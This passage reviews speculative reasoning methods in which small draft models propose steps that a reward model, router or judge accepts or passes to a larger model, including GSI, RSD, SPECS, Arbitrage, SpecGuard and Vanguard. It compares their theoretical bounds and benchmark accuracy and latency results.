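where π_i(y) is the probability that model i writes y. The extra factor m_i(y) divides the credit for a step among the drafts that could have produced it. For every step that the target model can write, these factors must add up to 1 over all N drafts, and a model that cannot write the step must have a factor of zero. The program then picks a draft with probability proportional to its weight, as in GSI. If the factors meet these conditions, each step needs only one draft model that can write it.

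The simplest choice is to set every factor to 1/N, but this meets the conditions only if each draft model can generate everything that the target model can. Suppose one draft model generates steps A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and another with probabilities 0.7, 0 and 0.3. GSI could never choose C from the first model's drafts or B from the second's. Combining equal numbers of drafts from both models with uniform factors also gives a wrong answer, because B and C get half their proper weight.

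| Step | First draft model | Second draft model | Result with uniform factors | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The results are for unlimited drafts at β = 2. The balance heuristic, an established alternative in multiple importance sampling, removes the error. It sets

m_i(y) = π_i(y) / (π_1(y) + … + π_N(y))

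with one term in the sum for each draft. The probability π_i(y) then cancels from the weight, which becomes π_B(y) exp(β r(y)) divided by that sum. It no longer matters which model wrote the step, only how likely the whole group was to write it. In the example, this choice converges to the tilted distribution. It takes more computation, because every draft model has to read every draft and calculate its probability.

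### Why the balance heuristic gives the smallest bound

For any valid choice of factors, Rowan and Khisti prove that the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the output, without rejection, is at most

log( 1 + e^(2β) × V ), where V = Σ m_i(y)² π_B(y)² / π_i(y)

with the sum running over all steps y and all drafts i. Only V depends on the factors, and each step can be treated separately. Suppose there are two drafts, and their models write a certain step with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15. Equal factors of 0.5 contribute 0.25/0.05 + 0.25/0.15 = 6.67 times π_B(y)². The balance heuristic uses factors of 0.25 and 0.75, which contribute 5 times π_B(y)².

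No other choice of factors gives a smaller V than the balance heuristic. Any valid set of factors equals the balance heuristic plus a change δ_i(y). The changes add up to zero for each step, because both sets of factors add up to 1. Expanding the square gives a term linear in δ_i(y) that contains m_i(y)/π_i(y). This ratio is the same for every draft under the balance heuristic, so the linear term is a constant times the sum of the changes, which is zero. The only other term the change adds to V is a sum of squares, which cannot be negative.

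With the balance heuristic, the bound becomes

log( 1 + e^(2β) × (χ²(π_B ‖ ψ) + 1)/N )

where ψ is the average of the draft models' distributions. Its χ² is never larger than the average of the separate models' values, but it can be larger than the value for the best of them. With three models and equal shares, 1 + χ² can be up to three times as large as for the best model alone. Mixing draft models is thus a form of insurance, which pays off when nobody knows in advance which one suits the prompt.

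Rowan and Khisti stress that minimising the upper bound does not necessarily minimise the divergence. Their bound also contains the factor e^(2β), so at β = 20 it is as uninformative as Theorem 1. They also consider giving some draft models more drafts than others, and show that finding the best split is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. But nobody can compute χ² over all possible steps, and the best split would change from step to step. They regard an equal split as more practical, partly because the slowest draft model determines the waiting time.

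### How several draft models performed

The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math as the target model and three 1.5-billion-parameter draft models: Qwen2.5-Math, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder. Each draft model generated a third of the drafts, whereas the GSI baseline took all its drafts from the Qwen2.5-Math draft model. The experiments tested each method on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and 100 from MATH500. All methods used Geuter and colleagues' values for β and the threshold. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

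| N | MMLU-Pro: GSI | Uniform factors | Balance heuristic | MATH500: GSI | Uniform factors | Balance heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 39 | 42 | 88 | 84 | 82 |
| 6 | 40 | 42 | 42 | 86 | 85 | 85 |
| 12 | 44 | 49 | 45 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| 24 | 49 | 45 | 48 | 87 | 84 | 86 |
| 48 | 44 | 43 | 52 | 89 | 82 | 89 |
| 96 | 47 | 42 | 44 | 89 | 84 | 87 |
| 192 | 52 | 51 | 44 | 87 | 83 | 87 |
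| Mean | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.3 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 85.9 |

A single answer from the target model alone was correct for 27% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 79% of the MATH500 questions, and all three methods improved on it. The differences between the methods are mostly too small to interpret. With 100 questions, the 95% margin of error for one result is about 10 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and 6 or 7 on MATH500. Comparisons are somewhat more precise than these margins suggest because the methods answered the same questions, but the results still vary considerably by chance. For example, the balance heuristic was 8 points ahead of GSI on MMLU-Pro at N = 48 and 8 points behind at N = 192. The most consistent pattern is that uniform factors scored below GSI in six of the seven MATH500 settings and matched it in the other.

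Rowan and Khisti emphasise that the mixture remained competitive although only a third of its drafts came from the model tuned for mathematics. They also found higher average tilted rewards than with GSI on MMLU-Pro, especially at small N, and higher tilted rewards with the balance heuristic than with uniform factors. Higher tilted rewards are a weaker result than more correct answers, because the methods select by tilted reward.

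The balance heuristic took 3% to 10% more time per step than GSI at N = 96 and N = 192, the only sizes for which the paper reports times. On MATH500 with 96 drafts, a step took 11.8 seconds instead of 10.7. These figures measure waiting time, not total computation, and the heuristic has to keep three draft models loaded instead of one.

The experiments did not test the situation that motivated the method. All three draft models are variants of the same base model, and GSI used only the one that Rowan and Khisti expected to best match the target model and the PRM. A test with a poorly matched draft model, or with draft models from different families, would show whether the weaker coverage requirement matters in practice.

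## How do other methods let a small model draft and a reward decide?

Guided speculative inference (GSI) is one of several methods in which a small model drafts text and the target model writes only part of it. They differ in how they score drafts, when they call the target model, and what they are designed to do. GSI, SPECS and reward-shifted speculative sampling are designed to match the tilted distribution. The others are meant to produce good steps while using the target model as little as possible, without targeting a particular output distribution.

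### One draft and a fixed threshold

*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the simplest of these methods, RSD. The draft model writes one reasoning step, and a PRM gives it a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold δ, usually 0.7, RSD keeps the step. Otherwise the target model writes the step, which RSD keeps without scoring. RSD doesn't use the target model's probabilities to decide whether to keep a draft step.

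Let ν be the probability that a draft fails the test. RSD then outputs a step y with probability

π_S(y) + ν π_B(y) if r(y) ≥ δ, and ν π_B(y) otherwise

In the running example with δ = 0.5, step A fails while B and C pass, so ν is 0.8. The output probabilities of A, B and C are 0.48, 0.39 and 0.13. The average reward is 0.42, compared with 0.37 for the target model and 0.29 for the draft model.

Liao and colleagues prove that RSD's average reward at each step is at least as high as the draft model's. This requires that the target model's average reward is no lower than the draft model's, and that the rule never accepts a lower score more readily than a higher one. The gain over the draft model has two parts:

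(covariance of acceptance and reward among drafts) + ν × (target's average reward − draft's average reward)

Neither part can be negative under those conditions. In the example, each happens to be 0.068.

This is a weak guarantee, because a developer satisfied with the draft model's quality would have no reason to run the target model. Comparing RSD with the target model is more useful. By the formula for the output, RSD's gain over the target model equals the probability of accepting a draft times the difference between the average reward of accepted drafts and the target model's average reward. In the example, this is 0.2 × (0.625 − 0.37), or 0.051. The gain cannot be negative if δ is at least the target model's average reward, but it can be if δ is lower.

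The guarantee barely constrains the output distribution, because very different distributions can have the same average reward. Suppose the draft model writes the same step every time and the PRM scores it 0.71. RSD then always outputs that step, even if the target model would write it only once in a million times. In that case, the KL divergence from the target model is 13.8, but the theorem still holds. At β = 20, GSI would give the same step a tilted reward of about 0.02 and reject it.

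The reward in the theorem is also the PRM's score. Suppose again that the PRM is wrong about step C, whose true reward is 0. With δ = 0.7, RSD accepts only drafts of C, and RSD's average true reward is 0.26, slightly below the target model's 0.27.

Liao and colleagues prove that a hard threshold for accepting drafts gives the highest average reward for a limited number of calls to the target model. If calls are unlimited, the best threshold is the target model's average reward at that step. A tight budget lowers the threshold because the program has to accept more drafts, although the published proof has a sign error that raises it instead. The best threshold changes from step to step, whereas RSD uses one value throughout.

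The next table gives accuracy with δ = 0.7 and a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The average covers six sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Draft and target models | MATH500: target alone | MATH500: RSD | Average: target alone | Average: RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 83.2% | 84.6% | 65.3% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | 85.6% | 88.0% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | 77.4% | 75.0% | 59.9% | 59.4% |
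| Llama 3, 1B and 8B | 49.4% | 50.4% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

The differences on MATH500 are within the margin of error for 500 problems, which is about 3 points at these accuracies. RSD's main benefit is less computation. With the 72-billion-parameter target model, it used nearly 4.4 times less arithmetic than the target model alone, including the PRM's share. With the smaller Qwen2.5-Math pair, the draft model solved 48% of the MATH500 problems without help, including 84% of those at the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 19% of those at the hardest.

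RSD depends heavily on its reward model. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, it scored 20.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, below the target model's 28.8%. A smaller PRM raised the score to 31.3%. Liao and colleagues also tried RSD on 805 open-ended prompts, using a reward model for complete answers because they knew of no PRM for general text. RSD's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 18.9% of the time, versus 24.5% for the target model and 7.1% for the draft model. They did little tuning of the threshold in this test.

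### Starting with the target model

Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *SPECS*, developed their method at the same time as GSI and select steps in the same way. The program generates n candidates for the next step and gives each the score

S(y) = log( π_B(y)/π_gen(y) ) + β r(y)

where π_gen is the model that wrote the candidates. The program then picks one with probability proportional to exp(S). S is β times the tilted reward for drafted steps and β times the ordinary reward for steps from the target model.

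SPECS divides the work differently from GSI. The target model writes the first steps, and the draft model takes over once the PRM scores at least one candidate above a threshold τ. In the test that motivated this design, the target model wrote the first eight steps of each solution and either model finished it. The draft model solved almost as many problems as the target model when the PRM scored the opening at 0.5 or more, but almost none when the score was lower. Cemri and colleagues say the program chooses a model for each new step, but their published pseudocode has no instruction for returning to the target model.

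SPECS never discards a drafted step to generate a replacement. It chooses which model will generate the next candidates before they exist, so the choice cannot favour some of them over others. With unlimited candidates, each step therefore follows the tilted distribution exactly, provided that the draft model can generate every step the target model can. GSI's fallback prevents it from matching the tilted distribution exactly, even with unlimited candidates.

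Cemri and colleagues prove a bound for the whole solution. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the KL divergence of the output from the tilted distribution is at most

H × C² × e^(2βR) / n^(3/2)

Here H is the number of steps and R is the range of the PRM's scores. This divergence divided by β is how far the output falls short of the best possible value of the objective, which is reward minus KL penalty. GSI's first theorem bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, which doesn't directly measure this shortfall.

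The bound rests on strong assumptions. C is the largest ratio of target to draft probability for any step, times the largest ratio of draft to target probability. In the running example, C is 2 × 1.33, or 2.67. A single step that is far more probable under one model than the other makes C large, even if the step is rare. GSI's bound uses the chi-square divergence, which weights such ratios by the target model's probabilities.

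The PRM must also be ideal, meaning that it scores each step as (1/β) × log(V after the step / V before the step), where V is the look-ahead average of exp(β × final reward) from the exact sampling rule. Tilting each step by this score is the same as tilting the complete response, so the bound applies to whole solutions, whereas GSI's theorem does not. In the earlier two-step problem, where the step rule wrongly preferred F, the ideal scores at β = 2 are −0.06 for F and 0.06 for G, so the program now prefers G.

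The theorem makes a minor error in assuming that the PRM's scores lie between 0 and R. The exponentials of the ideal scores average 1 under the target model, so some ideal scores must be negative unless all are zero. The proof relies only on the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so the bound still holds if R is defined as that difference.

Like similar bounds, this one is very loose. With two identical models, β = 20, R = 1, 11 steps and 256 candidates, it is about 6 × 10¹⁴, ignoring constant factors. An extension allows the PRM's scores to differ from the ideal ones by up to ε. This adds a term of order β × H × ε, which is 11 for ε = 0.05 and the same settings.

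The proof uses a random number of candidates that averages n and shows that the divergence then shrinks like 1/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent of 3/2 comes only from converting this result to a fixed n. A matching example shows that 1/n² is the best possible rate for the random version. This agrees with the earlier correction to soft best-of-N's claimed rate of 1/N.

The experiments used general-purpose models, 16 candidates per step and a PRM with 7 billion parameters. AMC23 is a competition set of 40 problems, and the other two sets are random selections of 100. In beam search here, the target model writes the candidates and the PRM chooses among them. Times are in seconds per problem.

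| Models and test | Beam search | Time | SPECS | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, AMC23 | 68.3% | 35.0 | 68.3% | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5, MATH500 | 75.5% | 21.3 | 81.0% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5, OlympiadBench | 43.7% | 25.4 | 44.0% | 24.6 |
| Llama 3, AMC23 | 32.5% | 32.1 | 36.3% | 44.2 |
| Llama 3, MATH500 | 39.0% | 18.9 | 44.0% | 22.9 |
| Llama 3, OlympiadBench | 22.0% | 30.1 | 20.0% | 31.7 |

SPECS cut the time by 3% to 26% with the Qwen models at this size, at equal or better accuracy. With the Llama models it was slower than beam search in every setting Cemri and colleagues tried, including those with 4 and 8 candidates. The target model wrote 78% to 98% of the steps in those runs, which left little time to save.

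With four candidates on MATH500, removing the log-ratio from the score lowered SPECS's accuracy from 77.0% to 71.5%, and having the draft model write every step lowered it to 65.0%. Starting with the draft model gave about the same accuracy as SPECS but took 13.0 seconds instead of 9.8, because it wasted time on drafts for hard steps.

Cemri and colleagues found that setting β to twice the token budget worked nearly as well as a full search. With a budget of 100 tokens, β would be 200, far above GSI's 20. A long step sums the log-ratios of many tokens, and dividing that sum by a β proportional to length gives something like an average per token.

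### Aligning only the draft model

In SPECS and GSI, a reward model scores text during generation. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead build the reward into the draft model beforehand. They fine-tune a small model on the preferred answers in a dataset of human comparisons, then train it further with direct preference optimization (DPO). The target model stays unchanged. The method aims to produce text that people prefer, judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the experiments don't cover mathematics.

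Ordinary speculative decoding cannot benefit from the alignment of a draft model, because its acceptance rule removes any influence the draft has on the output. It also becomes slow, because it rejects more of the draft's tokens. When Li and colleagues aligned the draft model for a target model with 6.7 billion parameters, the acceptance rate fell from 33% to 8%.

Their method changes the rule. The aligned draft model, π_S^r, proposes tokens, and the program accepts a token t with probability

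min( 1, π_B(t)/π_S(t) )

where π_S is the draft model after fine-tuning but before DPO. The reasoning is that alignment multiplies the draft model's probabilities by exp(β r), and ideal alignment would multiply the target model's probabilities by the same factor. The factor then cancels from the ratio, so the program can compare the two unaligned models and keep the effect of the reward. If it rejects a token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to

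max( 0, π_S^r(t) × (π_B(t)/π_S(t) − 1) )

When it accepts every drafted token, it doesn't add an extra one from the target model, as ordinary speculative decoding would.

Li and colleagues state that the output follows the tilted distribution exactly if the draft model is perfectly aligned, but their proof leaves out the normalising constants. The target and draft models' tilted distributions each have their own constant, Z, and these cancel only if they are equal. In the running example at β = 2, treating the steps as single tokens, Z is 2.449 for the target model and 1.971 for the draft model.

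| Token | Draft | Aligned draft | Chance of acceptance | Output | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The correct chance of accepting A would be 0.60. The output moves toward the tilted distribution, and its average reward is 0.49, between the target model's 0.37 and the tilted distribution's 0.54. In longer text, the constants change with every token because each constant depends on what its model might write next, so the result is an approximation even with perfect alignment.

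The experiments used answers of up to 128 tokens to prompts from the same preference data. Each cell shows the score from a reward model with 7 billion parameters, then the seconds per response.

| Target model | Plain generation | Speculative decoding | Best-of-N | Reward-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (N = 10) | 5.63 / 6.5 | 5.74 / 7.6 | 6.37 / 58.0 | 6.14 / 10.7 |
| OPT-6.7B (N = 5) | 3.21 / 5.5 | 2.00 / 3.1 | 3.28 / 22.7 | 3.88 / 7.8 |
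| OPT-13B (N = 5) | 3.13 / 9.5 | 3.85 / 14.9 | 3.49 / 69.4 | 4.06 / 13.6 |

Reward-shifted sampling was 2.9 to 5.4 times as fast as best-of-N, but slower than plain generation in all three cases. The comparison with best-of-N also favors reward-shifted sampling. Best-of-10 took nine times as long as one response, which suggests that the candidates were generated one after another, and generating them together would take much less time.

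The scores come from a single run and are hard to trust. Ordinary speculative decoding has the same output distribution as plain generation, yet it scored 0.72 higher with one target model and 1.21 lower with another. The gains from reward-shifted sampling, 0.51 to 0.93, are no larger than these unexplained differences.

The draft models may also not have been well aligned. In separate measurements, none of the three scored its best after DPO. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, scored 3.55 before DPO and 3.18 after it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on an assumption about alignment that is hard to check, and that a small draft model aligned for one task may do badly on others.

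### Would the target model do better?

RSD's best threshold at each step depends on how well the target model would do there. *ARBITRAGE* (Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) builds a method around this point. For example, the PRM might score one drafted step at 0.75 where the target model would average 0.95, and another at 0.4 where the target model would also average 0.4. RSD with a threshold of 0.7 keeps the first draft and regenerates the second, although only regenerating the first would raise the expected score.

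In one measurement, RSD sent 70% of all steps to the target model, and the new step scored no higher than the draft in about 40% of all steps, so more than half of the regenerations gained nothing. Some of the rejected drafts were essentially correct despite a low score. Other problems were so hard that both models made the same mistake.

The ideal rule would have both models write every step and use the target model's version only when its PRM score exceeds the draft's by more than a chosen margin. For any given share of steps taken from the target model, this rule gives the highest average score per step. But it saves no computation, because the target model has to write every step.

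Arbitrage replaces the comparison with a prediction by a small model called a router, which uses the solution so far and the drafted step to estimate the probability that the target model's step would score higher. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the target model writes the step. Otherwise the program keeps the draft. To train the router, Maheswaran and colleagues had both models continue from the same points in solutions to 30,000 mathematics questions, then labelled each pair of steps by which one the PRM scored higher. The router started from an existing PRM with 1.5 billion parameters and runs once per step, in place of a reward model.

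On MATH500, Arbitrage was up to 1.62 times as fast as RSD at about the same accuracy, using an 8-billion-parameter target model and a compressed copy of it as the draft model. On OlympiadBench, with a 1-billion-parameter draft model, it was up to 1.97 times as fast. The tests were run one problem at a time, with each model on its own GPU.

The router's estimates of the target model's advantage had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the actual advantage, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The router still classified about 70% of steps correctly, both among those where the draft was good enough and among those where the target model did better. Most advantages are close to zero, so much of their ordering may be noise that makes little difference to the result.

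Arbitrage isn't designed to sample from the tilted distribution, and its router learns the PRM's mistakes from the training labels. If the PRM overrates a type of wrong step that the target model tends to write, the router learns to call the target model where it is likely to write that step. Each pair of draft and target models also needs its own router.

### Judging without a process reward model

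A PRM usually covers one subject, such as mathematics, and has to run on every draft. SpecReason, a 2025 method by Pan and colleagues, uses the target model as the judge instead. According to *Vanguard* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the target model grades each drafted step from 0 to 9, and the program keeps the step if the grade is high enough. The target model therefore has to read every draft. Mao and colleagues also found that when a large model was asked to check a draft, the probabilities it gave were almost all near zero or one, so moving the threshold would change few decisions.

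Purohit, Narayanam and Pal (2026), in *From Tokens to Steps*, avoid a separate reward model by using signals from the generating models themselves. In their method, SpecGuard, the draft model writes 16 candidates for each step. A small language model turns each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program picks the candidate most similar to the others. Two checks on that candidate follow:

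1. The confidence check uses the lowest log-probability of any token in the step.
2. The grounding check measures how much of each token's attention goes to the problem and the earlier steps, and again uses the lowest value. Attention weights show which earlier tokens a model draws on when it produces a new one.

The program rescales confidence and grounding to between 0 and 1, weights them 0.3 and 0.7, and accepts the step if the weighted sum is at least 0.7. Otherwise the target model writes 16 candidates and the program again keeps the most typical one. Under this rule, a step with a perfect grounding score passes even if its confidence score is zero.

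SpecGuard has no target distribution. It chooses the most typical of 16 drafts, which favours whatever the draft model writes most often. This helps when errors are scattered and correct steps resemble one another. If the draft model makes the same mistake in most of the drafts, SpecGuard is likely to select a draft that contains it.

Purohit and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that every accepted step in a solution is correct. They assume that the checks accept correct steps with high probability and reject wrong steps with probability at least 1 − δ (a different δ from RSD's threshold). But they confuse the chance that the checks accept a correct step with the chance that an accepted step is correct. Suppose half of all drafts are wrong, and the checks accept every correct draft and catch half of the wrong ones. Over ten steps, their bound is about 0.18 at the average number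 of target calls, but the true probability is 0.06. The assumptions do support a simpler bound of (1 − δ) raised to the number of steps.

With Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, SpecGuard solved 85.4% of MATH500, compared with 83.0% for the target model alone and 82.4% for RSD. Majority voting among samples from the target model solved 84.9% but took much more computation. The RSD baseline used a small PRM. With a larger one, Liao and colleagues reported 84.6% for RSD, only four problems fewer than SpecGuard.

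The time comparison uses a variant of RSD that drafts 16 candidates and keeps the one with the highest PRM score. SpecGuard took 34 minutes on a set of grade-school maths problems, and this variant took more than 41. The variant solved 78.0% of MATH500, much less than RSD with a single draft, and Purohit and colleagues attribute this to noise in the PRM's scores. However, extra candidates don't always reduce accuracy. When Cemri and colleagues tested a similar variant with general-purpose Qwen models, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 77.8% with 4 candidates to 79.0% with 16.

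### Drafting for agents that see a screen

Vanguard, a method by Mao and colleagues, applies step-level drafting to agents that browse websites, operate phones or control household robots. Each step contains a few sentences of reasoning and one action, such as a click. A judge that reads only text cannot check whether the button to be clicked is on the screen.

A 2-billion-parameter draft model writes four candidate actions. A separate decision model receives the task, the screenshot and one candidate, and returns the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question about that candidate is "yes". The program keeps the candidate with the highest probability if that probability is at least τ, which was about 0.5 in the agent tests. Otherwise an 8-billion-parameter target model writes the step. Mao and colleagues used a commercial decision model without further training, and chose only the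 wording of the question and the threshold for each task.

If the judge's probabilities are accurate, a step accepted at threshold τ is wrong with probability at most 1 − τ. Picking the best of four candidates favours those the judge overrates, so the probabilities must be accurate for the selected candidates in particular. At τ = 0.5 the limit is 50%, which is too loose to be useful by itself. Whether to accept a step scored 0.55 also depends on how often the target model would get that step right, as with RSD and Arbitrage.

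Vanguard saves time only if

(time to draft four candidates) + (time to judge them) < (share of steps accepted) × (time for one target step)

If drafting takes 30% as long as a target step and judging takes 10%, the program must accept more than 40% of steps to save time. This is easier for agents that reason before every action, because their target steps are long. SpecReason's approach would add the time the target model takes to read all the candidates.

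The tests covered web browsing, 525 steps of phone use and 1,849 steps of household tasks. Vanguard was at least as accurate as the 8-billion-parameter target model on all three, and significantly more accurate on the web and household tasks, while the target model wrote fewer than half of the steps. It also completed far more episodes of two simple navigation games, tested on 100 episodes each, in which the agent's earlier errors affected its later steps. With a 27-billion-parameter target from another model family, Vanguard was faster and more accurate than that model alone.

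Mao and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of the drafts. At least one of the four drafts was correct about as often as the large model's single answer, sometimes on different steps, so a good judge can combine the strengths of both models. The gain was larger where the four drafts did well relative to the large model. The method still depends on a capable judge, which runs on its vendor's servers. The reported times include the wait for the judge's answers but don't account for the hardware it uses.

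### When the larger model makes things worse

The target model is not always more accurate than the draft model, though most of these rules treat it as the safer choice. On a set of Chinese middle-school maths problems, Liao and colleagues' draft model scored 75.2% and the larger target model 72.3%. RSD scored 78.2%, while ordinary speculative decoding scored 73.3% because it reproduces the target model's weaker answers. *To Intervene or Not* (June 2026) likewise found that guidance from another model sometimes made results worse. Calling another model whenever a draft looks doubtful can therefore reduce accuracy as well as take more time. Arbitrage's router reduces this risk only to the extent that the PRM correctly identifies the better of the two steps.

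### The methods compared

The table lists what each method aims at, which its actual output may only approximate.

| Method | What the draft model writes | What judges it | When the target model writes | Distribution it aims at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSI | N candidates for a step | PRM score and ratio of target to draft probability | The chosen draft's tilted reward is below u | Tilted, step by step, but the threshold shifts it |
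| RSD | One step | PRM score | The score is below δ | None |
| SPECS | n candidates for a step, once the solution looks promising | PRM score and ratio of target to draft probability | At the start, until a candidate scores above τ | Tilted, for the whole solution if the PRM is ideal |
| Reward-shifted sampling | Several tokens, after alignment to human preferences | Ratio of target to unaligned draft probability | Never alone; it checks every token | Tilted |
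| SpecReason | One step | The target model's grade | The grade is too low | None |
| Arbitrage | One step | A router trained on PRM scores | The router predicts a better step | None |
| SpecGuard | 16 candidates for a step | Similarity, confidence and attention | The combined score is below 0.7 | None |
| Vanguard | Four candidates for a step | A decision model that sees the screen | The best candidate's probability is below τ | None |

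## Does the combination improve accuracy for the time it takes?

With the same number of candidates, GSI is usually faster than soft best-of-N on the target model, by up to 39% in the published tests, but less accurate on average. Drawing fewer candidates from the target model also saves time, and usually worked at least as well in those tests. On the Qwen3 models, one ordinary sample per step from the target model was faster and more accurate than GSI with four candidates. GSI compares better with other methods that rely on a draft model. At large N, the reward model takes most of the time, so faster scoring could make GSI more attractive.

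### What the experiments measured

Geuter and colleagues tested two pairs of models. The Qwen2.5-Math pair has a draft model with 1.5 billion parameters and a target model with 7 billion, both specialised in mathematics. The Qwen3 pair is general-purpose, with 1.7 billion parameters in the draft model and 14 billion in the target. A PRM with 7 billion parameters scored the steps for both pairs.

The questions came from MATH500, OlympiadBench (olympiad maths), Minerva Math, GSM8K (grade-school maths) and MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and maths). The researchers used 500 questions from each, except for Minerva Math, which has only 272. They ran everything with three random seeds and with N from 1 to 256. The comparison methods were RSD and soft best-of-N on each of the two models. Soft best-of-N on the target model with N = 1 is ordinary sampling, because there is only one candidate to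 choose from.

The paper reports seconds per reasoning step and the average number of steps per problem. Users wait for the whole answer, so the table below multiplies the two to get seconds per problem, which the paper does not report. Each cell gives the average accuracy over the five benchmarks, then the seconds per problem.

Qwen2.5-Math, on H100 GPUs:

| N | GSI | RSD | Soft best-of-N, draft | Soft best-of-N, target |
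|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.4% / 2.9 | 53.6% / 2.1 | 50.4% / 1.7 | 58.2% / 3.6 |
| 4 | 59.5% / 4.6 | 57.8% / 3.3 | 55.5% / 3.1 | 61.3% / 5.8 |
| 16 | 60.0% / 8.2 | 58.7% / 6.3 | 57.8% / 5.4 | 62.1% / 9.9 |
| 64 | 60.7% / 21.4 | 58.6% / 17.4 | 58.1% / 16.1 | 62.4% / 21.5 |
| 256 | 60.7% / 75.4 | 58.5% / 62.4 | 58.7% / 61.7 | 62.5% / 65.3 |

Qwen3, on the slower A100 GPUs:

| N | GSI | RSD | Soft best-of-N, draft | Soft best-of-N, target |
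|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% / 8.4 | 57.4% / 6.0 | 51.5% / 4.7 | 67.5% / 13.7 |
| 4 | 65.2% / 15.0 | 60.8% / 11.2 | 56.6% / 9.4 | 68.9% / 20.7 |
| 16 | 66.9% / 33.3 | 60.9% / 27.8 | 58.5% / 26.4 | 69.4% / 45.1 |
| 64 | 67.0% / 93.9 | 61.5% / 85.6 | 59.7% / 79.5 | 69.6% / 119.7 |
| 256 | 67.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 70.0% |

The Qwen3 runs with N = 256 ran on different GPUs, so the paper gives no times for them. The 95% margins of error are mostly about 1 point for the average accuracies and 3% to 7% for GSI's seconds per step.

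GSI and RSD differ in how often they accept drafted steps.

| N | GSI, Qwen2.5-Math | RSD, Qwen2.5-Math | GSI, Qwen3 | RSD, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 90% | 81% | 95% |
| 4 | 77% | 95% | 88% | 97% |
| 16 | 82% | 97% | 92% | 98% |
| 64 | 84% | 98% | 93% | 99% |

RSD accepts almost everything once it has several drafts to choose from, so its accuracy stays close to that of the draft model alone.

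### Against the target model with equal N

| N | Qwen2.5-Math: time saved by GSI | Accuracy lost | Qwen3: time saved by GSI | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 3.8 points | 39% | 6.0 points |
| 4 | 22% | 1.8 points | 28% | 3.7 points |
| 16 | 17% | 2.1 points | 26% | 2.5 points |
| 64 | 1% | 1.7 points | 22% | 2.6 points |
| 256 | none (16% slower) | 1.8 points | not measured | 2.8 points |

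The paper's headline claim of up to 28% lower latency matches the Qwen3 result with four candidates, although the saving was larger with one candidate. Geuter and colleagues report that with 16 candidates, GSI completes 51% more steps per second than the target model. However, GSI needed 27.5 steps per problem, compared with 24.8 for the target model, so it solved only about 36% more problems in the same time.

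The extra steps also explain the slowdown at N = 256 on Qwen2.5-Math. One step takes 5.80 seconds with GSI and 5.88 with the target model, but GSI needs 13.0 steps per problem instead of 11.1.

According to the paper, GSI sometimes surpasses soft best-of-N on the target model. It did so in none of the 25 combinations of benchmark and N with Qwen3, and in five of 25 with Qwen2.5-Math. Four of those five were on OlympiadBench, and the fifth was a 0.1-point lead on GSM8K. OlympiadBench is unusual because the draft model is about as good there as the target model. With a single sample per step, the draft model solved 34.1% of the problems and the target model 32.9%.

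### Against the target model with a smaller N

Comparing methods at equal N is natural for a theory about approximating soft best-of-N, but a developer with a time limit can choose N freely. Most of the target model's improvement in accuracy comes from the first few candidates. Going from 1 to 4 candidates adds 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-Math and 1.4 for Qwen3, while going from 4 to 256 adds 1.2 and 1.1.

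On Qwen3, ordinary sampling from the target model solved 67.5% of the problems in about 14 seconds each. GSI solved 65.2% in about 15 seconds with four candidates and 67.0% in about 94 seconds with 64. With 256 candidates it averaged 67.2%, still no higher than ordinary sampling. GSI did better on some benchmarks, such as MATH500, where it scored 84.3% with 16 candidates against 82.4% for ordinary sampling. But the target model with four candidates scored 83.3% there and averaged 21 seconds per problem, compared with 33 for GSI with 16.

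On a plot of accuracy against time for Qwen2.5-Math, GSI with four candidates (59.5% in 4.6 seconds) lies almost exactly on the straight line between the target model with one candidate (58.2% in 3.6 seconds) and with four (61.3% in 5.8 seconds). A service could therefore get the same accuracy in the same average time without a draft model, by sending 57% of its problems to ordinary sampling and 43% to soft best-of-4. Using two or three candidates from the target model would probably do slightly better than this mixture, since the first extra candidates tend to help most, but the paper does not test those values. With 16 or more candidates, GSI is both slower and less accurate than the target model with four.

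GSI's most useful result is on Qwen3 with N = 1, where it solved 61.5% of problems in 8.4 seconds, 39% less time than ordinary sampling from the target model. Ordinary sampling solved six points more but took 14 seconds, so GSI suits a service that cannot wait that long and can accept the lower accuracy. A mixture of RSD and ordinary target sampling with the same average time would solve about 60.5%, so GSI's advantage is about 1 point, within the margin of error. With only one draft, there is no best-of-N selection, and the tilted reward is used only to decide whether to call the target model.

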